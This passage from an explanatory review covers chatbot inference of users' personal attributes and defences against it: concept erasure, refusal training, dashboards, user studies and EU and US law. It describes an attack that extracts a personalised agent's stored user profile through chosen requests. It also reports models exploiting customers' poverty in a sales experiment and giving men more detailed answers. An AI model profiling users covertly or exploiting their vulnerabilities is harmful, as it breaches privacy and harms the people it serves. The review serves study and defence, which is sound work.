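| Strategy | Share of rewrites using it | Share of these that worked |
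|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% |
| Making a detail more general | 19% | 67% |
| Making the statement ambiguous | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

The success rates in this table are higher than they would be for rewrites in general, because the researchers tried to select equal numbers of successes and failures. The ranking is still informative. Paraphrasing was the most popular strategy and the least effective, probably because it changes the wording but keeps the information that reveals the trait. The differences between the other four strategies are uncertain, since only about 14 of the rewrites used ambiguity and 12 used false or irrelevant details.

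Successful rewrites differed more from the originals than failed ones did, but scores on a standard measure of similarity usually stayed above 0.9 out of 1. This measure compares words and their meanings in context, so the score may barely fall when a rewrite drops the one detail that a chatbot needs.

### Erasing an attribute from the activations

Another approach edits the model's activations instead of the text. Linear concept erasure removes the directions a linear probe could use to predict an attribute. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier, removes the direction it relies on, and repeats until new classifiers can no longer predict the attribute.

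*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a single calculation. It relies on a proof that if the average activations are the same for every class, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. The proof holds for any loss that is convex in the classifier's score, as the standard losses for training such classifiers are.

The proof relies on a linear classifier's score being a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so the average score for women equals the score of a woman with average activations. With a convex loss, scores that vary around an average give at least as high an average loss as giving everyone the average score. The classifier therefore can't achieve a lower loss than it would if every woman had the average woman's activations and every man had the average man's. If those two averages are identical, the classifier can't use the activations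 to reduce its loss in telling women from men.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

new activations = x − W⁺PW(x − average x)

Here x is the list of activations. W rescales it so that the activations vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part related to the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For an attribute with two classes, the formula removes at most one direction from the activations.

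The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers or ranking by a linear score. Suppose an activation is always 0 for men, but 1 for three quarters of women and −3 for the rest. The average is 0 for both groups, so by the theorem a linear classifier gains nothing from this activation. But a nonlinear classifier can identify every woman by checking whether the value differs from 0, and ranking users by the raw value would place a random woman above a random man 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking when the averages are equal.

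Averages that are equal overall can also differ within a topic. Suppose another activation is high for women and low for men in chats about programming, and the reverse in equally common chats about cooking. The overall averages are the same, but a model can still recover the user's gender by combining the activation with the topic. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure across a whole dataset from erasure within each group that matters for a task.

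If researchers erase gender at only one layer and one word, later layers may reconstruct it from the rest of the conversation, because each layer can draw on the activations at earlier words. The LEACE paper addresses this with "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE erasure to every layer in turn. This prevents linear classifiers from reading the attribute at any layer, but the model's calculations between layers are nonlinear, so they may still recover it.

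Newer methods try to remove nonlinear traces too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) makes the whole distribution of activations similar across classes, which would remove the difference between 0 and the mixture of 1 and −3. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains a network to re-encode the activations without the attribute. The paper reports a better balance than earlier methods between hiding gender and predicting a person's profession from BERT, an older language model.

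*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) comes closer to studying real chatbot users. It tries to erase attributes from models' representations of people's self-descriptions on question-and-answer sites. Without erasure, probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted Stack Overflow users' gender with 74% accuracy and their location with 61%. Removing more directions from the representations improves fairness but reduces usefulness.

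A profile text is much simpler than a conversation, in which the user keeps adding clues. In a chatbot, editing one attribute may also change others, as often happens with steering. When Neplenbroek's team steered models towards having no information about the user, the models' answers became more stereotyped.

### Refusing to guess

Developers can also instruct or train a model not to guess. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise. They asked each model to infer whether the writer was male or female, Black or white, rich or poor, urban or rural, and more or less educated. The right response was to say that the question gave no indication.

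GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 named a group for almost every question, while GPT-5 nearly always declined. Models that guessed usually described a white, urban, well-educated and well-off person, and most of them chose "male" far more often than "female". Larger models did not consistently decline more often, so Panda and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to training. Instructing models to abstain substantially reduced guessing.

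The models guessed because the prompt asked them to, so these figures don't measure how often they would comment on a user's identity unprompted. The figures also don't measure what a model infers without stating it. GPT-5 was the most cautious model in this test, but in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiment its career advice varied with the user's favourite sport.

Training a model to decline a question changes its answer to that question, but the cue remains in the text and may still affect the model's activations and its answers to other questions.

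The same limit applies to a defence by Yan and colleagues, who append a short piece of text to a user's otherwise unchanged post to make some open models decline to profile the writer. On synthetic comments, it reduced four models' accuracy from 50–57% to below 7%. But an attacker who guessed at random after each refusal would still be right 13–18% of the time. The method also needs access to the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and one Qwen model often guessed after first refusing. A successful refusal protects the post from someone who asks for a profile, but it doesn't prevent a chatbot from adapting its advice to the writer.

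### Hiding the profile of a personalised agent

Some AI agents keep a profile of their user and act on it when they deal with other people or companies. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these outsiders can reconstruct the profile from the agent's choices. If an agent picks vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned diet, its user may be vegetarian. An outsider could test this guess by asking the agent to arrange catering, because a meat-heavy menu would count against it.

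This attack chooses each new request to distinguish between the remaining explanations. With up to 16 follow-up requests, it inferred the stored information with an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for the best earlier attack. It also worked on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, averaging 0.50 after at most three requests, though this test used only 20 stored facts per service.

They then tested three defences. PrivacyChecker examines whether each reply passes on information appropriately. The Theory-of-Mind defence assesses what the other party could do with a reply. Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control compares each of the agent's choices with the choice it would have made without the profile, and withholds choices once these differences reveal too much. The table shows how much the attack still recovered, averaged over four benchmarks, and how well the agent did its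 tasks. The benchmarks score tasks differently, so task scores can be compared only within a column.

| Defence | Profile recovered (F1) | PersonaMem-v2 | PersonaLens | ETAPP | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Theory-of-Mind | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Stateful Counterfactual | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Attackers recovered about 90% as much information with the Theory-of-Mind defence as with no defence, and about 65% as much with PrivacyChecker. Both defences check each reply separately, so an attacker can combine several replies that look harmless. The counterfactual defence hides more, but the agent performed worse with it than with the Theory-of-Mind defence on all four benchmarks. Loosening the threshold for withholding choices improved the agent's performance on all four but revealed more on three.

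Hiding what the profile says also did not make the user's preferences much harder to predict. The attacker's conclusions predicted the agent's later choices about as well under the counterfactual defence as under the Theory-of-Mind defence. Some loss of usefulness seems unavoidable when hiding preferences, because an agent that books vegetarian restaurants for a vegetarian reveals the preference through its bookings.

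### Showing users what the model infers

A chatbot could show users what it infers about them instead of blocking the inference. The dashboard by Chen and colleagues displays their probes' estimates about the user beside the chat, each with a confidence score. Users can set an estimate to 0 or 100%, which steers the model, and then regenerate the answer.

In the study, 19 people asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the dashboard was right 78% of the time about age group, gender and education. All participants were adults with a university degree, and 11 were women, so a display that always read "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right more often, about 86% of the time, assuming nobody was over 64. Over all turns, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women.

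The dashboard was useful even when it was wrong about the user. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses and could see on the dashboard that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. He also asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, and the chatbot shortened it to eight days when he set his socio-economic status to low. Three people noticed that they got more detailed answers when the chatbot treated them as men.

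Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to control them (6.0). But five found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred, and seven worried about privacy. Correcting the estimates can also be unpleasant, since someone with little money may not want to set a control to "low".

The study was small, and most participants had a background in science or technology. A dashboard also shows only the attributes for which someone has trained a probe, and adjusting one may change others it doesn't show. The dashboard would need much better tests on real conversations before users could rely on it to show everything that matters.

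### Which inferences people accept

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. Each participant rated about 12 inferences, half of which they picked themselves and half of which the software picked for their sensitivity. The inferences show what a model could conclude from the chats, which may differ from what ChatGPT had inferred.

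Participants were mostly curious rather than upset. Their average comfort with the 215 inferences was 4.0 out of 5, and they considered 77% of them accurate. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. One woman was startled that the system had inferred from her earlier conversations that she might be socially isolated.

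Participants did not always welcome accurate inferences. They saw little use in 23 of the 166 accurate ones, for example because they used ChatGPT for work and saw no need for it to have information about their family. Participants were uncomfortable with 15 accurate inferences and 22 inaccurate ones.

Comfort depended most on who would use the inference and for what purpose. Average comfort was 3.8 if the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.6 if advertisers used it, and 2.3 if other companies' tools used it to act for the user. The question combined recipient and purpose, so the study can't separate their effects. Even with the AI company, people were less comfortable with inferences about relationships (3.1) than about interests (4.2).

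These users were unusually familiar with AI and willing to have software analyse their histories, so other people may be less relaxed. Monteiro and colleagues suggest letting users accept or reject each inference when the system makes it, correct it later or let it expire, and decide for each recipient whether to share it. This would address most of the complaints but require many decisions, so users would need sensible defaults, such as sharing nothing with advertisers.

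### European rules

European law already gives people some rights over profiling. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information relating to an identifiable person, as Staab and colleagues note. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects, including health, economic situation, preferences and behaviour. Companies can legally profile people if they have a valid basis, such as consent. People can object in some situations, and they have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that affect them significantly.

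Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Personality and ordinary moods aren't on the list, though an inference that someone is depressed would concern health.

In August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the EU's rules on sensitive data to information that reveals such data indirectly (C-184/20). A Lithuanian authority published officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their spouses or partners. The court ruled that this counted as processing sensitive data, because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name. In a 2023 case involving Meta (C-252/21), it added that the protection doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct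 or whether the company was trying to obtain it.

A saved note that guesses a user's religion would therefore probably fall under Article 9 even if the guess were wrong. It is less clear how the rulings apply to an inference that exists only in a model's activations while it writes a reply. Almost every chat would count as sensitive data if the category included any text from which a model could deduce something sensitive.

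The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans emotion recognition systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, this includes the way someone types but not the text they write. The ban can therefore apply to a system that detects an employee's anger from tone of voice, but not to one that detects it from the words of an email.

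The Act also bans AI systems, including those that work only with text, that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a sales assistant that uses a customer's lack of money against them, as many models did in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, but losing a $420 refund may not count as significant harm. Emotional distress is covered only if it results from the person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

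These are the rules of both laws as originally adopted. The Commission proposed amendments to both in November 2025, so some details may have changed.

### Rules in American states

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but some states have relevant rules. California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends or behaviour. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers have a right to see such inferences, even those a company generated itself.

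In 2025, Illinois prohibited licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. Unlike the European definition, the ban isn't limited to biometric data.

Other laws require companies to look for signs of distress. New York requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts that users express. California requires a protocol for companion chatbots that includes referring such users to crisis services. Both laws focus on what users express, so they require less than recognising a crisis from implicit cues.

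### Reasons to allow some inference

A complete ban on inference would make chatbots less safe for some people. For example, a chatbot that can't tell a manic user from a healthy one may encourage a reckless plan. Age raises a similar problem, because a chatbot can't rely on the age users state, and checking everyone's documents would intrude on adults' privacy.

A California law passed in 2025 will require operating systems, from 2027, to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device and to pass an age range to apps. Chatbots would then have less need to infer users' ages, though parents or children could still enter a false age.

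The main objection is that a company can also use an inference made to protect a user, such as one about distress, to sell them something. Restricting what companies do with such inferences therefore seems better than forbidding them. This also fits the preferences of Monteiro's participants, who objected more to advertisers using the information than to the chatbot using it. OpenAI takes one step towards such a restriction by storing safety summaries separately.

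Separating purposes inside a model is harder, because the activations that help it respond kindly to a distressed customer are also available when it recommends a product. Regulators could check from outside whether the purposes are kept separate by comparing how a company's assistant treats distressed customers with how it treats others, as Jiang and colleagues did.
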